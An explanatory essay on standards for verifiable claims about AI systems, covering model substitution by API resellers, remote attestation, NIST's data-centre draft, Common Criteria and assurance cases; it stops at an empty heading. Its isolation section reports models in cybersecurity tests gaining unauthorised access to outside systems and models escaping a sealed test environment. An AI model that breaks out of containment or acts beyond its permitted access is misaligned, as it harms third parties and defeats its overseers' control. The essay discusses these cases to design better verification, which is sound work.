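# Secure and verifiable AI frameworks: how a standards body can define technical claims that others can check

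## What a verifiable claim about an AI system is

A secure and verifiable AI framework is a standard for the security claims that organisations make about AI hardware, software and services. It specifies which claims an organisation can make, what evidence each claim needs and who checks that evidence. AI developers and data-centre operators routinely claim, for example, that customers' data stays private or that a model has passed its safety tests, and outsiders mostly have to trust them.

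Suppose a hospital pays for access to a language model over the internet, and the provider says that the model answering its requests is the one that passed a published safety test. The hospital receives only text, which doesn't identify the weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model) that produced it. The hospital also can't see inside the provider's data centre.

A model's name does little to identify the model, because the provider decides which model answers requests made under that name. In September 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek was about to start answering requests for its V4 Pro model with the smaller V4.1 Flash, according to a blog post, The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). A customer who had validated a product on V4 Pro would get a different model without changing the code or the model name. Anthropic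 passes requests for its Fable 5 model to the weaker Opus 4.8 when a filter for sensitive content triggers, and notifies the user, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026).

Unlike those two companies, some resellers apparently do not disclose what they are doing. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten commercial gateways, which resell access to many developers' models through one account. The researchers asked the models 55 questions, five times each, and used a classifier trained to recognise each model by its answers. The classifier attributed 97% of the answers from the official GPT-5 service to GPT-5, but only 13% of those from one gateway that advertised GPT-5. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints from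 unofficial resellers that get around regional restrictions, and 11 failed a similar check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A hospital would want to know about such results, even though they are circumstantial evidence. Both teams describe them as consistent with substitution, not proof of it.

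The hospital could run such tests itself, but they have limits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish models from their quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer bits and so cost less to run. The classifiers did no better than chance. Cai and colleagues also describe how a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

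Black-box tests can also wrongly reject honest providers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, ran six published tests on a service that was serving the model it claimed, in nine legitimate configurations. Three of the tests rejected the service every time it switched off the model's reasoning mode. The paper's own method does much better. It writes the permitted configurations into the claim and checks whether any single one explains all the evidence. But for a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, the method has to use the developer's own service as the honest reference. It can therefore catch a reseller that serves a different model, but a hospital that buys directly from the developer can't use it to check whether the service still runs the model that passed the test.

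### Claims, parties and threats

From here on, a "claim" means a statement about an AI system or its infrastructure, worded so that evidence can show it true or false. This follows *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. An example is "The weights that answered this request are identical to the weights that the laboratory tested on 3 March." "Our model is safe" does not qualify because nobody has said what would count as evidence against it.

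The claimant is the organisation that makes the claim, here the provider. The relying party, here the hospital, acts on the claim and suffers the loss if it is false. The verifier is the person, organisation or software that compares the evidence with the claim. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true, such as a test record, an auditor's finding or a signed report from a machine. One organisation may hold several of these roles, but if the claimant is also the only verifier, the hospital still has to take the provider's word.

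Most of this vocabulary comes from computer security. The word "claim" needs care, because an engineer and a lawyer in the same drafting meeting can mean different things by it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses "claim" for a single piece of asserted information, often a name and a value, such as a software version number. In that document, a set of such claims makes up the evidence.

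Every claim also needs a threat model, which states which attackers the claim should hold against and what those attackers can do. A check that catches a careless engineer who loads the wrong file may be useless against a provider who cheats on purpose. A check that stops a dishonest employee with a password may fail against someone who can open the server and attach probes to the board. Without a threat model, "verified" has no definite meaning, and the claimant and the relying party will each interpret it in their own favour.

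### Four technical tools

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from any file, including a model's weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and with a sound formula, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore compare hashes to learn whether they hold the same model without showing each other the weights.

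A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A provider can still sign a false statement, so a valid signature does not show that the message is true.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated from the machine's owner and its other software. Running work inside TEEs to protect data during processing is called confidential computing. It matters here because the hospital's data, and any evidence of what happened to it, are on a machine the provider controls.

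Remote attestation is a procedure in which a machine uses a key held in its hardware to prove to a distant party what software it has loaded. The machine, called the attester, signs a report containing hashes of its software. The verifier compares those hashes with the ones it expects from an approved system. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a bank's server might refuse to deal with any machine that cannot show it is in a known good state.

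By combining these tools, the hospital could ask for an "attestable model identity", which the Taiwanese report says industry and lawyers have called for. Each answer would carry a hardware-signed statement with the model's identifier, a hash of its weights, their numerical precision and a hash of the system prompt (the standing instructions that the provider gives the model). The hospital's software could compare the weight hash with the one in the safety test report.

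That works only if the test report contains a hash. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that an evaluator without access to the model cannot be confident that a result came from the model in question, or that nobody changed the model afterwards. The testing laboratory has to record what it tested in a form that somebody else can match later.

### Frameworks, standards, profiles and certification schemes

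The hospital could write these demands into its own contract, but every customer would then word them differently and every provider would build different evidence. Preventing this is the usual reason for a standard. People in this field use "framework" for almost any document, so a drafter has to know which kind is under discussion.

A framework, in the narrow sense, organises a subject by supplying vocabulary and a list of things to consider. Organisations can follow it in many ways. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A technical standard states requirements, ideally precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a product meets them. In January 2026, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a standard for AI cybersecurity, EN 304 223, after national standards organisations approved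 it by vote. It has 13 principles and requirements that run from secure design onwards. People use the two terms loosely. For example, IDM's trade report on EN 304 223 is titled *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*.

A profile sets the choices in a framework or standard for one setting. For a hospital's chatbot, for example, it specifies which requirements apply and which options the provider must use. A certification scheme adds rules for who may test or inspect a product, which requirements they check it against, and what the resulting certificate covers. The checking itself, whether by test, inspection or certification, is called conformity assessment.

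An organisation can follow a respected governance document and still have no evidence to show the hospital. Hillier (2026), in *AI Governance Verified*, an individual's proposal to the IETF, complains that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not produce a verifiable artefact, and that NIST's framework issues no certification. The criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is a little harsh, since certification bodies audit companies against it. But the certificate covers how a company runs its AI work, and the hospital cannot use it to check which weights answered a request. A secure and verifiable AI framework would therefore have to be mostly a technical standard, whatever its title, with profiles and a certification scheme attached.

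A standards body can decide what an organisation must do to honestly claim that it conforms to a standard. It can sometimes bind its own participants. Brundage and colleagues mention that ETSI requires holders of patents essential to a standard to license them on fair terms, and that a breach can lead to claims under contract or antitrust law. But a standards body cannot make a provider adopt the standard or open a data centre to inspectors. That takes a law, a regulator, or a customer large enough to write the standard into its contracts.

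### Where the idea comes from

Brundage and colleagues wrote their 2020 report after a 2019 workshop, with contributors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to check whether anyone followed them. The report argues that people who board aircraft rely on a system of technology, law and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety, and that AI had no such system.

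The report gives three reasons for wanting claims that others can check. People affected by AI deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Users and policymakers can raise their demands once they can see whether developers meet them. And a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a reason to cut corners too. One of the report's ten recommendations is that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI.

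Its most useful idea for a drafter is a method from aviation, nuclear power and defence called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. Someone writing an assurance case (a structured argument for a claim) breaks a large claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and states any remaining assumptions. The hospital's claim has three parts: the laboratory tested weights with a certain hash, the provider's server loaded weights with the same hash, and the answer came from that server without being altered on the way. A test record could support the first, attestation the second, and a signature the third. The argument also assumes that the chip maker's keys are still secret, which the hospital can do little to check.

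In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of its report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) argues that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it throughout the systems' life. NTIA thought that voluntary certification could help buyers if it were rigorous and independent. It considered mandatory certification before release, in effect a licence, impractical for all AI systems, though several commentators wanted it for the riskiest models. Others objected that licensing would protect large incumbents, who can afford the paperwork. The same objection applies, in a milder form, to any voluntary standard that customers come to expect.

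### The economic case, and the main doubt

Sellers of AI services know what they are running and buyers do not, which Cai and colleagues call an information asymmetry. Economists have long known that this can damage a market even when many sellers are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer values a full model at $10 per unit of use and a cheap substitute at $4, and that the two cost $8 and $2 to provide. A buyer who cannot tell them apart and thinks either equally likely will pay at most $7. At that price, an honest seller of the full model loses $1 per unit and must leave the market or start substituting. Buyers who expect this will offer only $4. Honest providers therefore have a commercial reason to want a standard.

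In an essay, IFP compares AI services to used cars before the odometer. IFP argues that once sellers could show how far a car had travelled, wary buyers came back and the market thrived. But sellers have sometimes wound odometers back, and even an accurate mileage reading doesn't show the condition of the brakes.

The main doubt about verifiable claims is that the ones that can be checked may not be the ones that matter. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a policy brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that many properties of advanced models are hard even for their developers to verify, because nobody can yet read a model's inner workings reliably. According to the brief, what can be verified now or soon includes how much computing power a developer uses, where the chips are, where training data came from, and whether the developer followed a testing protocol. But the hospital wants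 to know whether the model will give a patient dangerous advice. Brundage and colleagues concede that not all important claims can be verified. A committee under pressure to publish will be tempted to standardise whatever is easy to measure.

The doubt is serious, but the identity claim still matters. A hash match is trivial by itself, yet the value of a safety test depends on it, because a result obtained on one model is poor evidence about another, however good the test. When Zhang and colleagues ran safety tests through unofficial resellers, some harmfulness scores were well below those of the official model and others were nearly twice as high. The identity claim is therefore worth having, provided that nobody presents it as a safety certificate, since proving which model was tested does not improve a weak test.

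As of late 2026, no standards body has published a complete framework, but parts of one are appearing quickly. ETSI's standard is in force. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two partners have handed TRACE, a specification for evidence about running AI systems, to the Linux Foundation (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*). The Linux Foundation also launched the Appia Foundation in June to standardise evidence of AI trustworthiness (BriefGlance, 2026, *Appia Foundation Launches to Forge a Standard for Verifiable AI Trust*). NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives its user. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*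 in September, so a customer told that a model passed those tests cannot look up what they required.

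## Deciding which claims to standardise

A committee writing this standard will find more candidate claims than it can handle, because everyone involved in an AI data centre wants assurance about something different. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes a three-way "trust dilemma": customers want their data to stay private, model owners want their weights protected from theft and sabotage, and the data-centre operator wants protection from malicious code that customers might run. Governments have demands of their own.

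Claims about how safely a model behaves fall mostly to human auditors. The other candidates form seven groups.

| Claim about | Who wants it | How far an outsider can check it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and location | Governments that restrict chip sales, parties to a possible treaty, importers who want to show they comply | Approximately, from signal delays; demonstrations exist |
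| Firmware and configuration | Operators, model owners, customers | Well when the machine starts, less well while it runs |
| Secrecy of model weights | Developers, governments | The protective measures, yes; the absence of a leak, no |
| Isolation of a test environment | Developers, testing firms, anyone a model might attack | Open connections, yes; undiscovered flaws, no |
| Identity of the model served | Customers, regulators | Yes, if the whole service runs inside TEEs; otherwise only circumstantially |
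| Training data and compute | Copyright holders, regulators, rival states | Who made the statement, yes; whether the data list is complete, mostly no; total compute, roughly |
| Logging of use | Auditors, regulators, accident investigators | Later changes, yes; missing entries, only with difficulty |

### What it would take to check each claim

Interest in chip location comes largely from Washington, where officials want to know whether restricted chips have reached China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Summary* (2026), a post by the research institute MIRI on how to verify a treaty limiting AI development, also includes chip location among the things governments would need to know.

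One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of fibre away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations of delay-based methods on Nvidia's H100 chips.

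Nvidia and its own trade association seem to disagree about whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but he has nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The bill would also allow periodic inspections instead of tracking signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive.

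Whatever the method, a location claim needs a chip identity that nobody can copy to another chip. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) lists this as an open problem.

Evidence about firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine before its operating system loads, is much more developed. Each stage of start-up can hash the next before handing over control, and the machine can report those hashes through remote attestation. Demand is also strong. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre, because malicious firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. They single out the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on a server's motherboard. It lets administrators, or an attacker who takes it over, remotely restart the machine, change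 its boot settings and update its firmware.

Secrecy of weights is harder to verify because it is a negative claim, and no measurement made today can show that nobody copied the weights earlier. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, says that frontier weights represent investments of hundreds of millions of dollars and that a thief could easily use them. It also notes that the files run to terabytes, which helps the defender. A terabyte takes about 93 days to transfer over a connection limited to one megabit per second, but a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. An inspector can test such a limit, and Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres could impose one. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a disk and carrying it out, and it might not stop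 distillation, in which an attacker sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers.

Isolation matters most when developers test how well a model can attack computers. In cybersecurity tests built by an outside firm, Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its partner had known about the connection.

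The prompts contained a false claim about the environment, and nobody had compared it with the network settings. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment's only outside connection goes to the model's own interface. A short network test can establish that. That test would not have helped OpenAI, whose models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A standard could therefore support the claim that an environment had no open route to the internet when a test began, but the claim that the model cannot get out is much stronger. Anthropic also wants partners to have the model try to escape under close supervision. A failed attempt is some evidence for the stronger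 claim, though a more capable model might succeed the following month.

Ruiloba Portilla describes a scheme from earlier research for verifying which model a provider is serving. The provider loads its whole service into TEEs, auditors evaluate it there, and a public registry holds the resulting certificate. Customers can then ask for proof that each answer came from the audited model. The scheme adds overhead and is poorly suited to frequent updates, since every new version needs another audit. It also brings auditors close to the weights, which worries developers.

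Copyright holders and regulators want to know what data a developer trained on. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends tying each statement about a model or its data to a signed identity, so that a buyer can reject statements from signers it doesn't trust. This establishes who made a statement, but not whether the statement is complete. Ruiloba Portilla notes that current methods of proving what went into a model can miss small additions of harmful data and don't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

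Governments care more about training compute than customers do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that countries might refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see that rivals are doing the same. Inspectors could estimate compute from the number of chips and their running time, or from sensors that record power draw and heat. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the sensors' large margins of error make them best suited to catching large violations.

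Guo and Tomlinson expect the gateway that receives customers' requests to log both the requests and the model's answers. An operator can use a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes a record without revealing it, to show that nobody has edited the log since the commitment was made. The commitment doesn't show that the operator logged everything.

Logging also conflicts with privacy. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, has urged NIST to define "Confidential AI" assurance levels so that providers can show they are technically unable to read customers' data. The hospital from the earlier example may well want this protection, but also a full record for investigators after an accident. A committee that standardises claims about confidentiality and logging separately could produce a standard that no provider can meet in full.

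### What NIST's draft covers and leaves out

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, appeared in July 2026 in response to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It divides the computing environment into four zones:

- The computing zone holds the servers, AI chips and fast networks that train and run models.
- The data storage zone holds training data, models and other files.
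- The access zone connects the data centre to the outside world and includes the gateway for customers' requests.
- The management zone holds the tools with which administrators configure, monitor and defend the rest.

The draft discusses threats under 14 headings. Some are familiar from ordinary cloud computing: denial of service, insiders, compromised suppliers, and customers who break out of their virtual machine into the host. Others are more specific to AI. Attackers can poison training data or copy a model by distillation. A chip that fails to clear its memory can expose one customer's data to the next. Faulty chips sometimes make arithmetic errors without reporting them, which could corrupt a model even without an attacker. The draft also counts AI agents as insiders.

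The proposed solutions fall into six groups. The first three are to strengthen the access zone, log and monitor activity, and require human approval for critical actions such as putting a model into production. The fourth is to build workflows that survive hardware failures, which happen every day at this scale. The fifth combines "zero trust" (checking every user, device and request as if an intruder were already inside) with confidential computing and a hardware root of trust (a component that the other checks rely on but that nobody can check). The sixth is to design data centres for security and verification from the start.

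The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. This is odd because its own threat list includes suppliers and insiders, yet most of the remedies for those threats fall outside its scope.

SP 800-239 is more useful to someone drafting claims as a list of dangers than as a source of wording. Its two sentences on "verification-by-design" promise users, operators and exporters continuous compliance results, but don't specify what those results would report. "Strong monitoring" is too vague for an inspector to test a data centre against. But some of the recommendations are easy to turn into checkable claims. For example, the advice on human approval could become the claim that a named person approved the hash of this model before it went into production, and a signed record could support that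 claim.

The wording deserves care even though the draft is voluntary and its comment period has closed. The US law firm Wiley warns in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications have ended up as requirements in government contracts. Wiley also observes that the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, customers and model owners, but its discussion of security measures emphasises the operators more.

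### Where existing security standards fall short

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines several of the most widely used security standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls and ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. It concludes that they work well in the settings they were written for, which do not include training frontier models.

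Training clusters are hard to secure partly because huge amounts of data pass between the chips inside, often with nowhere to inspect it. Conventional security concentrates on data entering and leaving a building, and monitoring tools made for ordinary corporate networks may not keep up with the traffic inside a cluster. It is also harder to plan a response to an attack, because stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

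Existing standards also don't name the things that most need protection. Long training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that allow work to resume after a failure, and a thief could steal any of them. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that current standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them. An operator could therefore pass an audit while controlling its checkpoints less tightly than its office email backups.

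The remaining gaps the study identifies concern management systems, hardware and its suppliers, and physical security, including stray electromagnetic signals from which a well-equipped spy might recover data. The study recommends an overlay, a set of additions and adjustments to an existing standard, starting with the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems. That seems right for most of the gaps, since people drafting a new standard would spend years rewriting sound rules about passwords and door locks.

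The two documents complement each other. The think tank considers only data centres that one organisation owns and uses for training, which excludes the hospital's shared chatbot service. NIST's draft covers shared services but not the building. Both identify firmware and the baseboard management controller as weak points, which is a fairly good reason to put firmware claims near the top of the list.

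### A survey of 84 standards

Ruiloba Portilla compiled 84 standards and specifications from 19 organisations to find out how much of the technical groundwork for verifiable claims already exists. Seventeen mainly concern attestation, and 28 at least touch on it. But the total overstates the relevant coverage. GlobalPlatform, an industry body, contributed the most standards, 17, mostly about the interfaces and management of TEEs, and Ruiloba Portilla rates only about a quarter of those as highly relevant.

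Only one of the 84 concerns runtime protection, which means defending software while it runs. Three other tasks have no standard at all in the survey:

- Sampling: a verifier reruns a random selection of the provider's past work to see whether the results match.
- Log commitments: a provider commits to its activity records in an agreed format, so that others can detect later changes.
- Verified disclosures: an approved program reads confidential records inside a TEE and releases only a summary, with proof that it computed the summary correctly.

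Verified disclosures are what the hospital would need to reconcile privacy with logging.

These results need some caution because AI tools did much of the work. Ruiloba Portilla, a participant in a research mentoring programme, used Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to find the standards. AI tools then sorted them, rated their relevance and helped judge whether they were adequate. A person double-checked the output, but errors remain. For example, in the full list, the note beside CycloneDX, a format for listing a product's components, is about Arm's technique for isolating software. "None" therefore means that none turned up among these 84, and a committee should search again before it commissions anything new.

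The survey's figure for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, is likely to be its most quoted, but it exaggerates the gap in standards. Only 14% of the standards (12 of 84) apply specifically to GPUs, while another 56% apply to any kind of processor. These include SPDM, a protocol with which a device proves its identity and which GPU attestation uses, according to one of the survey's notes. The list also includes TDISP, a protocol for connecting devices to TEEs, and a standard for encrypting data on the link between them, although Ruiloba Portilla writes that no standard governs the secure channel between a TEE on an ordinary processor and the memory of a GPU.

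The complaint about incompatible vendors is better supported. Each chip maker has its own attestation system, and the Confidential Computing Consortium has asked the British government to help standardise attestation reports across AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia. In May 2026, NIST published a draft on confidential computing for cloud workloads in *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), but a common report format would still need the chip makers to agree.

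Work on some of the other gaps started after the survey. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep checking a machine after it has started. According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* (2026), they wrote it for a working group that formed because the industry had no standardised approach. The TRACE specification also deals with running systems. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes cryptographic records of AI decisions, though so far it is one person's submission to the IETF. In another IETF draft, *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for providers to declare how outsiders may verify their controls. They deliberately kept the format neutral on threats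 and protective measures, so somebody still has to choose the claims.

### A rule for choosing

A standards body should decide whether to standardise a claim by considering demand, how well others can check the claim, cost, and the harm if the claim is false. To show demand rather than just interest, a relying party must be able to name a decision it would make differently if the claim were false, because a claim that doesn't affect anyone's decisions prevents no harm, even if it is easy to check.

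The four can be combined in a rough calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is false and *d* the chance that a check reveals it. Let *h* be the loss that the relying party avoids when the check works. Checks can also backfire: a customer who sees a certificate may drop other precautions, so let *a* be the extra loss when a false claim passes. Let *c* be the cost of producing and checking the evidence. Each check is worth its cost if

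*p* × [*d* × *h* − (1 − *d*) × *a*] > *c*

which rearranges to

*d* > (*a* + *c*/*p*) / (*h* + *a*).

Demand then determines how many such checks there will be to repay the fixed cost of writing the standard.

Suppose one claim in twenty is false, catching a false claim saves $1 million, missing one costs an extra $200,000 through false reassurance, and the evidence costs $5,000 per claim. The check must then catch at least 25% of false claims to be worth its cost. If the stakes are ten times higher and the evidence costs the same, the minimum falls only to 17.5%, and it stays above about 17% however high the stakes are. A claim that hardly anyone can check is therefore not worth standardising just because the stakes are high, although high stakes do justify spending more on a check.

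No committee will have reliable values for these quantities. Before July 2026, for example, Anthropic would presumably have said there was almost no chance that its sealed tests had an open internet connection. The calculation also leaves out deterrence, although some claimants will behave better if they expect a check. Still, a committee can often see that one of the quantities is extremely large or small, and that may be enough to decide.

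The standard should include the claim that a test environment has no open route to the internet. A network test before each run takes very little effort and would probably catch the kind of misconfiguration that Anthropic had. Finding the problem afterwards took far more work. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. The people likely to be harmed are outsiders who have no contract that would let them demand this claim, so a committee that consults only paying customers could easily miss it.

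A claim about the identity of the model served suits an optional profile for medical and other high-stakes uses better than a requirement for every provider. Model substitution is evidently not rare among unofficial resellers, and attestation could detect it well, but running an entire service inside TEEs and approving a new hash after every update costs money. A hospital has good reason to pay for that, unlike someone asking for a recipe.

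"Nobody has copied the weights" is a poor claim to standardise, even though the harm from a theft could be enormous, because a check has little chance of exposing a theft that left no trace. Certifying it might make things worse by persuading a government or an investor to relax. The committee could instead standardise narrower claims that an inspector can test: that the operator has listed every location holding weights or checkpoints, that only certain named people have standing access to them, and that the outbound connection cannot exceed a stated speed. These checks would still not catch an employee who carries the weights out on a disk. Preventing that depends on guards and staff vetting, which SP 800-239 leaves to its companion initiative.

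## Writing a claim that can be tested

Suppose the provider tells the hospital, "The model you are using is the one we tested." Two honest inspectors could examine the same data centre and disagree about whether that is true. One might take "the model" to mean only the weights, while the other includes the instructions and filters used with them. "Using" could refer to this morning's answers or to every answer since the contract began. If the hospital finds a discrepancy, the provider can choose a reading that keeps the statement true.

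To rule that out, a testable claim needs nine fields:

| Field | What it states | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The exact thing the claim is about, identified by a hash, serial number or version | The claimant replaces the thing and keeps the claim |
| Property | What is true of the subject, in terms someone can observe | The parties argue about what "same" or "secure" means |
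| Scope | The customers, sites, requests and configurations covered | The claimant proves it for one server and customers assume it holds for all |
| Period of validity | When the claim starts and ends, and what ends it early | Salespeople repeat in November what was true in March |
| Threat model | Who might try to make the claim false, and what they can do | A check against accidents passes for a check against fraud |
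| Required evidence | The records the claimant must produce, and who signs them | The claimant offers whatever is cheapest or most flattering |
| Decision rule | Which results mean accept, reject or inconclusive | Two verifiers reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence |
| Assumptions | What the verifier takes as true without checking | The claim fails through a dependency nobody was watching |
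| Not claimed | Nearby statements that a reader might wrongly infer | Readers mistake an identity check for a safety certificate |

The decision rule is easy to leave vague, especially when the evidence is statistical. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test of whether a service's answers come from the advertised model, and tries it on quantised, fine-tuned and entirely different models. Suppose a claim relied on such a test, and the test wrongly rejected an honest provider 1% of the time. A hospital that ran it daily would have about a 97% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider at least once a year, if the daily results were independent. The rule therefore has to specify the threshold, the number of tests and what happens after a failure.

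The evidence field matters as much as the rule, because the verifier can't apply a rule without evidence. Cai and colleagues found that an auditor with a reference copy of the model can use log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next pieces of text, to detect even quantisation. A claim that depends on these scores must require the provider to return them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many auditing methods need internal data or trusted instrumentation that hosted services don't offer.

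### Common Criteria

Security laboratories have long tested claims about smart cards, firewalls and operating systems using the Common Criteria, the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. An AI standards committee could borrow three of its constructs.

The target of evaluation is whatever the evaluators examine, which may be a product, part of a product, or several products together. Common Criteria (2022) requires the target's boundary to leave no doubt about whether a given part is inside it, and forbids presenting an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product. It also bans misleading product labels, such as calling a product a "firewall" when it is secure only if everyone who can connect through it is benign.

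A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, independent of any particular design, and a security target lists them for one specific product. For AI, the committee could write a profile for hosted models with verifiable identity, and each provider could then write a security target naming its own service and hardware. Evaluators use the security target to determine what to examine, and customers can read it afterwards to see what the evaluation covered.

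The committee also decides how closely a security target must follow the profile. Under "exact" conformance, a provider can't add its own requirements, which makes products easy to compare. Under "demonstrable" conformance, a provider can meet a requirement in another way if it explains how. Demonstrable conformance would probably suit AI better for now, since each chip maker has its own attestation system.

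Common Criteria also describes threats well. It defines each threat as an adverse action by an agent against an asset, and the description can include details such as the agent's expertise, resources and motive. In the hospital's case, an operations manager at the provider might replace the model with a quantised copy to cut costs.

The Common Criteria's treatment of assumptions would be dangerous to copy for hosted AI models. Evaluators accept assumptions about a product's surroundings without testing them, and Common Criteria (2025) notes that administrators are typically assumed to follow the security policies at all times. This makes sense when a bank buys a firewall and its own staff run it. But a hosted model's administrators work for the provider making the claim, so copying the usual assumption would mean assuming that the provider is honest, which is what a customer such as a hospital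 wants to check. A committee should instead include the provider's staff in the threat model as potential attackers.

The method also takes the list of threats as given and does not examine how the drafters arrived at it, so a laboratory can test correctly against the wrong attackers. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), warns that irrelevant properties or unsuitable methods can make the results meaningless.

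### Assurance cases

Common Criteria works best when the product has a clear boundary. The hospital's claim depends on a laboratory's records, a provider's servers and a chip maker's keys, so it needs an assurance case to show that together they support the conclusion. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, 2022) standardises the parts of an assurance case and maps its terms to those of the claims-arguments-evidence form and two other notations. A committee can therefore require assurance cases without choosing a notation.

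The standard has a useful format for evidence. Each item records the artefact itself, the scope in which it applies, its uncertainty (including how credible its source is) and the assumptions behind it. For example, the scope of the laboratory's test report might be "these weights, at 16-bit precision, with this system prompt". If the provider serves the model at 8 bits, the report is still genuine, but the scope entry shows that it no longer applies.

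Writing out the argument can also expose a missing step. The earlier argument for the hospital's claim covered the laboratory's test, the weights that the server loaded and how the answer reached the hospital. All three parts can be true while the claim is false, because the server might have also loaded an untested model and used that one to answer. The argument must therefore also show that the server's software sends all the hospital's requests to the tested weights.

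ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 regulates the structure of an assurance case but explicitly places no requirements on the quality of its contents, so a claimant can produce a well-organised case for a bad conclusion. The standard advises presenting as much uncertainty as possible to counter unconscious bias, but this seems unlikely to restrain a provider trying to win a contract. Someone independent has to read the case, and software can't yet be relied on to do it alone. Assurance cases are therefore better suited to setting out the reasoning behind a claim than to the thousands of checks that a busy service needs every hour.

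### Machine-readable claims

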